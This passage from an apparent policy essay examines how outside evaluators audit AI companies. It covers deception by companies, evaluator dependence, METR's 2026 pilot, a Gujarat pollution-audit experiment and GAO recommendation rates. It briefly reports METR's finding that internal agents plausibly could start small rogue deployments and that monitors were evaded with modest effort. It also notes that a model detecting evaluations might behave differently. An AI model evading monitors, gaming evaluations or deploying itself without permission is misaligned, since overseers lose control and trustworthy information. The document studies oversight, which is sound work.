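A company might instead answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. The evaluator then has records only of how the old model answered the audit questions. The new model could give the same answers to those questions and behave differently elsewhere. Repeating the old questions would miss this, so the evaluator has to draw new ones after each update.

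Both arguments assume that the evaluator has no source of evidence outside the company's control. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they wrote that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best current audits reached only the lowest. Most published evaluations therefore depend partly on the company being honest about what it supplied.

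### Retesting, ordinary accounts and cryptographic proof

The simplest defence is to repeat the tests on the public product after release. An evaluator can check whether the model files are identical if the weights are public, but can compare only behaviour if the model runs on the company's servers. Retesting comes too late to prevent a harmful release, and the public product's safeguards may hide abilities that the evaluator measured without them. It also fails if the company recognises the evaluator's account.

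Evaluators can avoid that problem by using ordinary accounts that the company cannot connect to them, which is the nearest equivalent to testing a car on the road. They send the same kinds of prompts through these accounts and the official channel, then compare the results. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests from the official account but only 90 per cent from ordinary ones. With about 430 independent requests through each channel, the evaluator has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. If the rates are 99 and 98 per cent, the evaluator needs about 2,300 requests through each for the same chance of detecting it.

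Such sampling has practical limits. The company may recognize the evaluator from the prompts, since few ordinary customers send hundreds of requests about pathogens, and may close the accounts for breaking its rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow established practice. An evaluator who does find a difference is in the same position as the West Virginia researchers in 2014, because the company can attribute the discrepancy to a technical problem.

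Cryptography could show which model produced an answer without revealing the model. The company would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would almost certainly change if the weights did. It would attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model had produced it. An evaluator could check that the tested model and the one serving customers had the same commitment. Producing these proofs takes far more computation than producing the answers, so they are impractical for everyday use with the largest models. Secure hardware that signs a record of the software it runs would take less computation, but the evaluator would have to trust the hardware and whoever has physical control of it.

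Proof that the tested system was the one in use would not have caught Volkswagen. The car that the researchers drove on the road had the same software as it did in the laboratory, but it behaved differently in the laboratory because the software detected the test. A model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation would also pass an identity check. A proof that covers only the weights would also miss changes to the instructions and filters around the model, which can alter its answers considerably.

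None of these defences works well for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders have no public product to retest and no ordinary accounts to open. A cryptographic commitment can confirm that an evaluator tested a particular internal model, but not that the company has no others. To check for others, the evaluator needs access to the company and a way to compare its list of models with other records. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see how a company allocates its computing power. Those records could reveal a model missing from the list, because running a model at scale takes a lot of hardware.

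## Evaluators who depend on the company they evaluate

An evaluator who notices that a company has narrowed, delayed or edited an evaluation must decide whether to say so, knowing that the company will choose whom to invite next time. The company does not need to threaten evaluators, because they can work out what they would lose if they were not invited back.

Even an evaluator who cares only about informing the public can feel this pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator expects to carry out ten more evaluations at a company, and that one harsh sentence in a report would raise the chance of losing them all by five percentage points. By including the sentence, the evaluator would lose half an evaluation on average (10 × 0.05). If the evaluator thinks the sentence is worth less to the public than half an evaluation, leaving it out looks like the responsible choice. The same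 reasoning applies to every sentence that is awkward for the company, and it always favours the company.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. Projects that controlled the design but not these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to carry on without a provider's approval. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from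 a provider as only partly under its control. By that standard, METR controls its donations but does not fully control the free model use it gets from AI companies.

### METR's account of its 2026 pilot

Outsiders cannot see what an evaluator chose to leave out of a report, so evidence of this pressure has to come mostly from evaluators themselves. METR described it unusually frankly in its report on the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

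The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the pilot's design and some of METR's judgements during it.

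As a result, the companies could withdraw silently, which gave each of them a strong bargaining position even if it never mentioned leaving. METR's confidentiality rules could also make a later withdrawal hard to notice. METR warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because doing so reveals information by exclusion. The rule protects companies that share unreleased models in confidence, but staff who follow it cannot easily tell anyone that a company has stopped inviting them.

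METR also set what it called "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and the published report lost some interesting details that supported its main claims. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. Any careful author might drop such a claim, but the same test has to apply to praise. If a report includes ten borderline claims that flatter a company and omits ten equally well-supported ones that do not, it will mislead readers, even though the evaluator could defend each omission. METR does not say whether it was equally strict with favourable claims.

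METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it meant the report put little pressure on whichever was doing worst.

METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It thought the pilot was an excellent step towards a repeatable assessment, but it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability and wanted clearer disclosure standards in future. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), addressed to its supporters, called the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

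The report does contain unwelcome findings. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, although they could not have made them highly robust. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic had also disabled or evaded the company's monitors with modest effort. METR evidently did not suppress its main unwelcome findings, so its relationships with the companies probably affected details and comparisons more than the central conclusion, but only METR and the companies know what it left out. To measure how much dependence changes findings, researchers would have to compare auditors who depend on their clients with similar auditors who do not.

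### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, makes that comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations. The researchers put 233 plants under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

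Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies revisited plants to check some of the readings, without announcing in advance which ones. In the second year the auditors also received a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true emissions were typically higher. The reform made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that they falsely reported as compliant. The plants under the reform then cut their pollution, because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

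Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of auditors who happened to work under different rules. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the overall result cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat visits. The findings also may not carry over to AI evaluations, because measuring pollution is very different from judging whether a model might deceive its developer.

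### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment addresses the threat of not being invited back most directly, because the company no longer chooses the evaluator. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small, but with a draw among even four or five of them, a harsh report would not hurt its author's chances of getting the next assignment. Making the company accept the draw would be difficult, because an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily could turn away the one selected, whereas the plants in Gujarat were already subject to an audit system.

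Central payment also removes the pressure to please a client who could hire someone else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating. The paper proposes that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that an independent administrator select and pay the evaluators. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in independent evaluation, but their proposal follows the same logic as the Gujarat reform.

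A voluntary fund would be weaker. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for the leading AI companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first instalment coming from the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. No evaluator would then depend on one company for its fee. But if companies could stop contributing, the fund's managers would have to worry about offending them, just as evaluators do now.

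Repeat checks might work better for AI than for factories in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator run the same tests on it, while a factory's emissions can change between visits. If a test has a clear result, such as whether the model completes a hacking task, the second evaluator could quickly check whether the first reported it accurately. Judging whether a model has hidden goals is harder, because two honest evaluators may disagree and neither has an instrument to show who is right. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for repeat tests and barring both the companies and the original evaluator from vetoing them.

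The accuracy bonus is the hardest measure to apply to AI evaluations, because paying it requires knowing the right answer, and nobody can yet say how accurate an estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe was. Paying evaluators for each failure they find would replace one bias with another. Kalkar and colleagues reject that idea and suggest paying for completed stages of work, whatever the evaluators conclude.

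### Pressure on employees and outside researchers

An independent evaluator can still miss things if the people who know about them are afraid to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised this concern. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

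Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers described him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

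OpenAI disputed this, describing a "breach of trust" and saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain which information was involved or what each person had done. Korbak may have needed to talk to METR for his job but told it more than he was allowed to, so his account and OpenAI's could both be partly right. Outsiders do not have enough evidence to settle the dispute.

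Whoever was right, the dismissals could affect other employees. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. An employee who knows that a colleague was fired over contact with an evaluator, but not what he did wrong, has good reason to say less. Clear rules would help. Even OpenAI's later list of staff whom Apollo could approach at least made it clear to those people that they were allowed to talk.

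A company can also put pressure on researchers it never invited. The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser extension that collected data on the ads shown to volunteers who installed it. This gave the researchers evidence that Facebook did not control. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its data interfaces, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). It accused them of breaching its terms by scraping, which means collecting data from a website automatically.

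Facebook's Mike Clark wrote that the company had tried for months to give the researchers "the precise access they've asked for in a privacy protected way" (quoted in Carroll, 2021, *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*). Facebook also cited its obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Commission denied that its rules justified Facebook's actions, according to NYU's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*.

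The researchers suspected another motive. Laura Edelson, who led the project with Damon McCoy, said the closure came hours after they told Facebook they were studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Flux (2021) quotes her remark, but also notes that shortly before the 2020 election Facebook had sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop using the extension. The dispute therefore began before the study of the attack, so the timing alone does not prove retaliation.

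The Markup pointed out that Facebook left the browser extension running. But without personal accounts, the researchers could not use Facebook's public research tools, whose data they combined with data from the volunteers. In *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote that they had to suspend their investigations. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project also lost access, including some who were measuring vaccine misinformation. A company that closes a few accounts can therefore interrupt the work of many people who have no dispute with it.

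### Safeguards and the next invitation

Evaluators use several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Most deal with money, jobs or lawsuits, but leave the company free to choose a different evaluator next time.

Some evaluators refuse payment. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR goes further by refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies, and it publishes a list of its supporters. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose but still needs access to do its work. It may also need access to raise money, since METR emphasised its "unprecedented access" in a progress report to its funders.

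Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). This helps protect the current report, but a company that dislikes the conclusions can still decline to buy another. Dependence does not always silence an evaluator, though. Apollo complained publicly about how OpenAI had interpreted its assignment.

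Disclosing conflicts helps readers decide how much to trust a report. Apollo also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. But removing individuals cannot solve the problem when every evaluator of unreleased models needs the company's permission. METR's account of its pilot is a good example of disclosure, but the companies remained just as free to exclude METR afterwards.

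Cooling-off periods make evaluators wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed, or with one of its rivals. GovAI recommends considering them, along with rotating evaluators between reviews, and cites their use in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. Waiting reduces the temptation to please a future employer, and rotation stops an evaluator from becoming too friendly with the staff. Both shrink an already small pool of experts. If the company chooses the replacement, rotation also lets it remove a critical evaluator without openly dismissing them.

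A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and stay within agreed limits. GovAI suggests writing one into the evaluation contract and preserving any whistleblowing rights, so that fear of a lawsuit does not lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Some proposals for AI also protect researchers' accounts from suspension. That version would be more useful in a case like Facebook's, where the harm came from the loss of accounts, provided that both sides agreed on what counted as good faith. Neither version requires a company to give anyone early access to its next model.

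The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the findings. The Forum has since added conditions for embedded assessments, which GovAI describes as full editorial control, managed conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties, and no payment that depends on the result.

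Transluce plans to report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot under the AEF-1 standard, which will let readers see where they fell short. But Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes the evaluator already has access. The standard could strengthen evaluators' bargaining position if every credible evaluator refused to work under conditions that fall below it, because a company could not then replace a strict evaluator with a compliant one. But even the evaluators with the most to gain from accepting such conditions would have to refuse.

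A longer commitment would do more to reduce an evaluator's dependence on being invited back. GovAI warns that a company that arranges each review separately may do so mainly when it expects good results. A fixed schedule or continuous access takes away some of the company's choice over timing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, has stronger protection. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and that separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a critic on its own, though the board still relies on Meta for further money. An AI company could make a similar commitment to an evaluator's access, but no evaluator has published terms that go so far.

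### Evaluators' own beliefs

Critics also suspect evaluators of bias against the companies, or at least towards alarm. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. Many members of this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Someone who already believes that may look harder for signs of danger or read an ambiguous result as a warning.

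Some White House officials and AI executives complained that existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials answered that the field had always been small and that former employees of AI companies were well suited to evaluating models.

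These biases might not cancel out. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being too lenient toward the company that gives it access. METR's pilot report partly fits that pattern, because it avoided comparing companies but warned that rogue deployments would probably become much more robust within months. It also fits the simpler explanation that METR reported what it found. METR has published reassuring conclusions too, including that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company.

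Evaluators can disclose a marriage or a previous job and withdraw from a particular case, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. They would have lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks require intervention. That would limit an evaluator's influence over which questions to ask, but not over how to interpret the answers. Having evaluators with different outlooks repeat the same tests would help with interpretation, but the company would have to give them all access.

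A company can also use the accusation of ideology as a respectable reason to drop a critical evaluator. At present it does not have to give any reason. Under the system that Kalkar and colleagues propose, it could challenge its assigned evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

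## How often audit recommendations are carried out

Even when an auditor gets full access and publishes everything, the auditee can ignore the report. Public auditors therefore track an implementation rate, the share of their recommendations that auditees carry out within a stated period. The rate depends heavily on how long the period is, what counts as carrying out a recommendation, and who decides.

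### How GAO calculates its rate

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. It made 1,833 new recommendations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. By then, agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, below its target of 80 per cent, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025*.

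GAO itself decides whether an agency has implemented a recommendation. Its staff must verify and document the agency's actions, and may interview officials, obtain documents or search the agency's databases. Agencies sometimes refuse to give auditors the records they want. When staff propose counting a recommendation as implemented, a senior executive and GAO's quality assurance office review it. Partly implemented recommendations do not count as implemented in the rate, so GAO considers the rate conservative.

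Until 2025, GAO gave agencies four years to carry out its recommendations. It added a fifth year because many problems now involve several agencies and take longer to fix. In GAO's historical data, agencies had carried out 70 per cent of recommendations after four years and 74 per cent after five.

GAO's figures for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 both describe recommendations it made in fiscal year 2020. Agencies had carried out 70 per cent of them after four years, the period GAO used for its 2024 figure, and 77 per cent after five, the period it used for 2025. The rise shows that agencies kept working through those recommendations, but it is not evidence that they had become more responsive to newer ones.

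Auditors may also close a recommendation that nobody has carried out. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) reviews 114 recommendations about a law on how the government sets goals and reports results. GAO had addressed 53 to individual agencies and 61 to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. By July 2025 it had closed all 53 agency recommendations, but it closed two of them as "not implemented" because time or circumstances had made them obsolete. OMB had implemented 43 of its recommendations. Overall, GAO had closed 84 per cent of the recommendations, and the government had implemented 82 per cent. The difference is small here, but an auditor who closed many obsolete recommendations could report a high closure rate even if auditees had done very little.

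Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, also use the term "resolved", which can be mistaken for "carried out". In federal auditing, it normally means that the agency and its auditor have agreed on what to do. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) included some "resolved" recommendations in its list of those to the Environmental Protection Agency that remained open on 31 May 2025.

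### Why priority recommendations take longer

GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities because carrying them out could, for example, save large sums or end serious mismanagement. GAO told the Secretary of Energy in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), one of its letters to agency heads, that his department had implemented five of 30 priority recommendations since the previous letter. The table shows this measure alongside the five-year rate for seven agencies. The figures for Veterans Affairs come from the website Legis1, which cites GAO.

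| Agency | Five-year rate, all recommendations | Priority recommendations implemented since the last letter | All open recommendations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 94% | 1 of 9 | 77 | GAO, June 2026 |
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 2 of 29 | 217 | Legis1, figures for May 2026 |
| Treasury | 77% | 4 of 32 | 125 | GAO, June 2026 |
| Energy | 73% | 5 of 30 | 270 | GAO, July 2026 |
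| NASA | 72% | 0 of 3 | 46 | GAO, August 2026 |
| Internal Revenue Service | 72% | 1 of 26 | 238 | GAO, June 2026 |
| Defense | 67% | 17 of 79 | 1,567 | GAO, July 2026 |

Together these agencies implemented 30 of 208 priority recommendations, or 14 per cent. Defense implemented the largest share of its priority recommendations, even though it has the lowest five-year implementation rate. EPA has the highest five-year rate but implemented only one of its nine priority recommendations.

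Much of the difference between 77 and 14 per cent comes from the length of the period. Suppose that agencies implement the same fraction *q* of their outstanding recommendations every year. A five-year rate of 77 per cent then requires

1 − (1 − *q*)^5 = 0.77,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.25. Ordinary recommendations would therefore move at about 25 per cent a year. At 14 per cent a year, agencies would implement a little over half of the priority recommendations in five years. This is only a rough comparison, because the gaps between letters ranged from about nine to 15 months.

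The way GAO chooses priorities probably explains much of the rest. It gives the priority label only to recommendations that are still open, so those that agencies carry out promptly never reach the list. Some recommendations on the list are old. In December 2019, GAO recommended that NASA produce a full cost estimate for its Artemis III mission, and NASA has still not done so. GAO's historical data suggest that agencies are generally slow to carry out old recommendations. With 30 per cent outstanding after four years, agencies typically implemented another four percentage points in the fifth year, or about 13 per cent of what remained. That is close to the pace for priorities, although agencies implemented 23 per cent of what remained in the 2020 batch.

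The implementation rate was similar in the previous round of letters. In its 2025 letters, GAO reported that the Treasury had implemented 4 of 34 recommendations, EPA 3 of 12, Energy 3 of 27 and NASA 2 of 5. The combined rate was 15 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the same four agencies in 2026. Numbers for a single agency vary more. Energy had implemented seven recommendations the year before, according to GAO's 2024 letter.

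The length of an agency's list of priority recommendations is a poor measure of its progress, because GAO also adds and removes priorities. Defense's list shrank by 26 in about a year, but the department had implemented only 17 recommendations. GAO removed the priority label from another 16 and added seven. The Internal Revenue Service's list grew because GAO added two priorities while the agency implemented one. The Treasury's list fell from 32 to 28, and GAO attributed the whole reduction to recommendations the department had implemented.

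### What a high rate can hide

The five-year rate gives every recommendation equal weight. If an agency received 50 recommendations and carried out 47 minor ones but not the three most important, it would score 94 per cent, the same as EPA. EPA's unfinished priorities include a plan to modernise air quality monitoring and a national programme on harmful algal blooms. Both take time, and the programme also needs another agency's cooperation.

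Some other recommendations involve much smaller changes. In 2020 GAO recommended that the Federal Emergency Management Agency tell recipients of disaster grants how to report suspected fraud. The agency added this information to its guide in January 2025, too late to count under the old four-year measure but in time for the new five-year one. The new measure gives this change the same weight as a reform of the whole grant programme.

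Under GAO's implementation rate, an agency gets the same credit for acting on a recommendation in the first month as in the fifth year, and none after that. In 2016 GAO advised the Department of Education to set minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the department did so in October 2024. GAO recorded the change as a benefit of its work, but it came years too late to count toward the implementation rate.

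Implementation rates are higher over longer periods. GAO (2026) states that agencies have implemented about 84 per cent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. Agencies have had 15 years to act on some of these recommendations and only a few months to act on others, so the figure cannot be compared with the 77 per cent.

An auditor can also raise its rate by recommending easier changes. GAO wants its recommendations to be specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to go to someone with the authority to act. An agency can do little with a vague demand, but these requirements also favour changes that the agency was already likely to accept. GAO sets the target, makes the recommendations and counts how many are carried out, so it has an obvious opportunity to inflate the rate. The figures show no sign that it has done so, since its published rate has been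 below 80 per cent every year since 2020 and it has kept the 80 per cent target for 2026. A rate near 100 per cent year after year would raise the question of whether an auditor was avoiding more difficult recommendations.

Measuring results avoids some of these problems. GAO recorded $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2025, mostly using estimates from agencies, congressional committees or the Congressional Budget Office. Stronger checks on pandemic loans accounted for $16.6 billion, more than a quarter of the total. GAO also estimates that its open recommendations could save between $132 billion and $251 billion, or two to four times the benefits it recorded that year. A count of recommendations doesn't show that so much of the value may lie in the open ones. But GAO must show that its work caused a benefit before claiming it, which is often difficult, and advice on preventing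 a rare disaster may have no measurable result.

### Public lists, letters and laws

GAO tries to get agencies to act on stalled recommendations by repeatedly drawing attention to them. It updates a public database of recommendations every day, and in fiscal year 2025 it sent 31 letters about priority recommendations to the heads of departments and agencies. That year it also wrote for the first time to the chief financial and chief information officers of some agencies, who may be more directly involved in the work.

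The law requires agencies to publish their own lists too. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, part of its fiscal year 2027 budget request, gives the status of open recommendations from GAO and the department's inspector general. The members of Congress who decide the department's budget can therefore see which recommendations it has not carried out.

Congress can go further by holding hearings on an agency's progress, withholding money or writing a recommendation into law. It has written some of GAO's recommendations to OMB into law. In April 2023 GAO recommended that OMB report publicly, at the end of each four-year period, on progress towards the goals that several agencies share. Congress made this a legal duty in 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented in April 2025 because of the new requirement, so OMB got credit for an obligation that Congress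 had imposed on it. The same law set a deadline of February 2026 for publishing the next goals, in line with another GAO recommendation, which GAO still listed as open in September 2025.

Even a legal requirement can take years to carry out. Congress required a public inventory of all federal programmes in 2011. OMB published a partial one in February 2024 and added tax breaks in January 2025, more than ten years after GAO had recommended including them. Eleven recommendations about the inventory were still open in September 2025.

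Recommendations seem harder to carry out when they require agencies to cooperate. Of the 18 recommendations that OMB had not fully implemented, 15 concerned issues spanning several agencies. Individual agencies had implemented 51 of the 53 recommendations addressed to them. An agency head can order a change within the agency, but OMB often has to get many agencies to act together.

These cases do not show how much letters, hearings or laws raise implementation. GAO writes letters about important recommendations that are already stalled, so slow progress on them is weak evidence that the letters fail. Similarly, if committees hold hearings about the most troubled programmes, slow progress afterwards is weak evidence that hearings fail. GAO reports that hearings have also become rarer. Its senior executives testified 46 times in fiscal year 2025, about half the target of 90. GAO could measure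 the effect of its letters by randomly choosing which of a group of similar stalled recommendations to include, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned auditors to plants. If agencies then implemented more of the recommendations in the letters than of those left out, the letters would be the likely reason.

### OpenAI's response to advice on gpt-oss

The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss is a rare case in AI where both the company and an evaluator published a count of the recommendations carried out. Before releasing the model's weights, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether a malicious user could raise its biological, chemical or cyber capability to the "High" level in OpenAI's risk policy. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received a draft paper, non-public details of the experiments and a one-hour question session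 with the paper's authors.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts the recommendations from all the reviewers together. METR (2025) counted its own.

| Who counted | Which recommendations | Carried out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All outside recommendations | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| OpenAI | Those that reviewers called high-urgency | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| METR | All of METR's recommendations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
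| METR | METR's high-urgency recommendations | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The two sets of figures are inconsistent. METR's 17 recommendations leave five for the other reviewers, but six of OpenAI's 12 high-urgency items remain after subtracting METR's six. One of the organisations may have merged some recommendations or classified their urgency differently. METR also understood OpenAI to have adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table lists eight as adopted.

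A disagreement about one item may explain that last difference. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR classified the item as only partly addressed because OpenAI had described a "holistic process" and had not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had set them, so outsiders cannot check whether the company applied the same standard before and after it saw the results.

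METR was more lenient about another recommendation, which asked for graphs of how performance on both biology and cybersecurity tests improved when the model had more computing power to answer. METR found such graphs for only one test in OpenAI's paper but still counted the recommendation as implemented. Under GAO's rule against partial credit, METR might have counted seven recommendations as implemented instead of eight.

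By its own count, OpenAI carried out nine of the 12 recommendations that METR had marked as high-urgency, but only two of the other ten. At GAO, by contrast, the most important recommendations seem to be carried out most slowly. Much of this difference probably arises because METR marked items as urgent before OpenAI had responded, whereas GAO picks its priorities from the recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out.

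OpenAI's rules for the review also affected the rate. A recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could implement it within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It also had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. METR did not review whether OpenAI should release the weights. A company that excludes slow or awkward recommendations in advance should find it easier to carry out a large share of the rest, so OpenAI's 50 per cent cannot be compared directly with GAO's 77 per cent.

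The recommendations OpenAI adopted took very different amounts of work. Some needed only clearer wording in the paper. Another led to a new test built from 52 laboratory procedures, for which scientists wrote questions about realistic mistakes. OpenAI also added training data on finding errors in such procedures. METR considered this skill especially important because ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct laboratory procedures, was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert score. The changes gave OpenAI better evidence for its decision but did not alter the conclusion that gpt-oss was below the High level.

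A company can have good reasons to reject advice. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not. METR thought ProtocolQA could be decisive, so adopting every recommendation might have made the assessment worse. In its model card, OpenAI explained why it rejected this and two other high-urgency recommendations, but gave no reasons for the other eight it did not adopt. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for rejecting advice, but the public cannot assess those that neither organisation published.

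METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish this follow-up. This did not change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, whose contents OpenAI regarded as confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to the advice about criteria, the one high-urgency item METR considered unfinished. Readers need to know what a company was doing before it received advice to judge whether it acted on that advice, and here they had to rely on METR's description.

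### Anthropic's February survey and August report

METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, including the report's staff survey, is harder to convert into an implementation rate. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, and wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It also thought the report's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

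The miscounted survey answer was the easiest of these problems to fix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assumes that Anthropic will revise the report to make clear that one person never directly answered the question. METR published this update alongside its original review and advised readers to rely on the original review. This is good practice because new readers of a corrected report may not know that an outsider found the mistake. In March, METR had similarly published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

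METR's larger criticism was that the February argument had missed the danger of AI accelerating Anthropic's research. By August Anthropic was estimating how much AI had done so. METR's advice may have prompted this change, but Anthropic also had a reason in its own risk policy, which already set a threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", still described the improved analysis incompletely, and a record showing only whether Anthropic had implemented the recommendation would leave that out.

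METR could follow the issue from one report to the next because Anthropic let it review the same section twice, in reviews published on 8 May and 5 November. GAO's staff, by contrast, must update the status of every open recommendation at least once a year, whether or not the audited agency wants them to. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could ask for regular follow-up. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust has the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August one.

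## Public auditors refused by the government bodies they audit

Unlike AI evaluators, public auditors have a legal right to see the records of the body they audit. In the United States, agencies have disputed that right for years at a time, and the auditors have not always won.

An inspector general works inside a federal department, investigates its programmes and staff, and reports to both the head of the department and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives each inspector general access to "all records" available to the department that relate to its programmes. Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Conyers, who had both voted for the Act, wrote to the Justice Department to remind it of this wording because its inspector general was not getting all records (Grassley and Conyers, 2014).

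### The FBI's exceptions to "all records"

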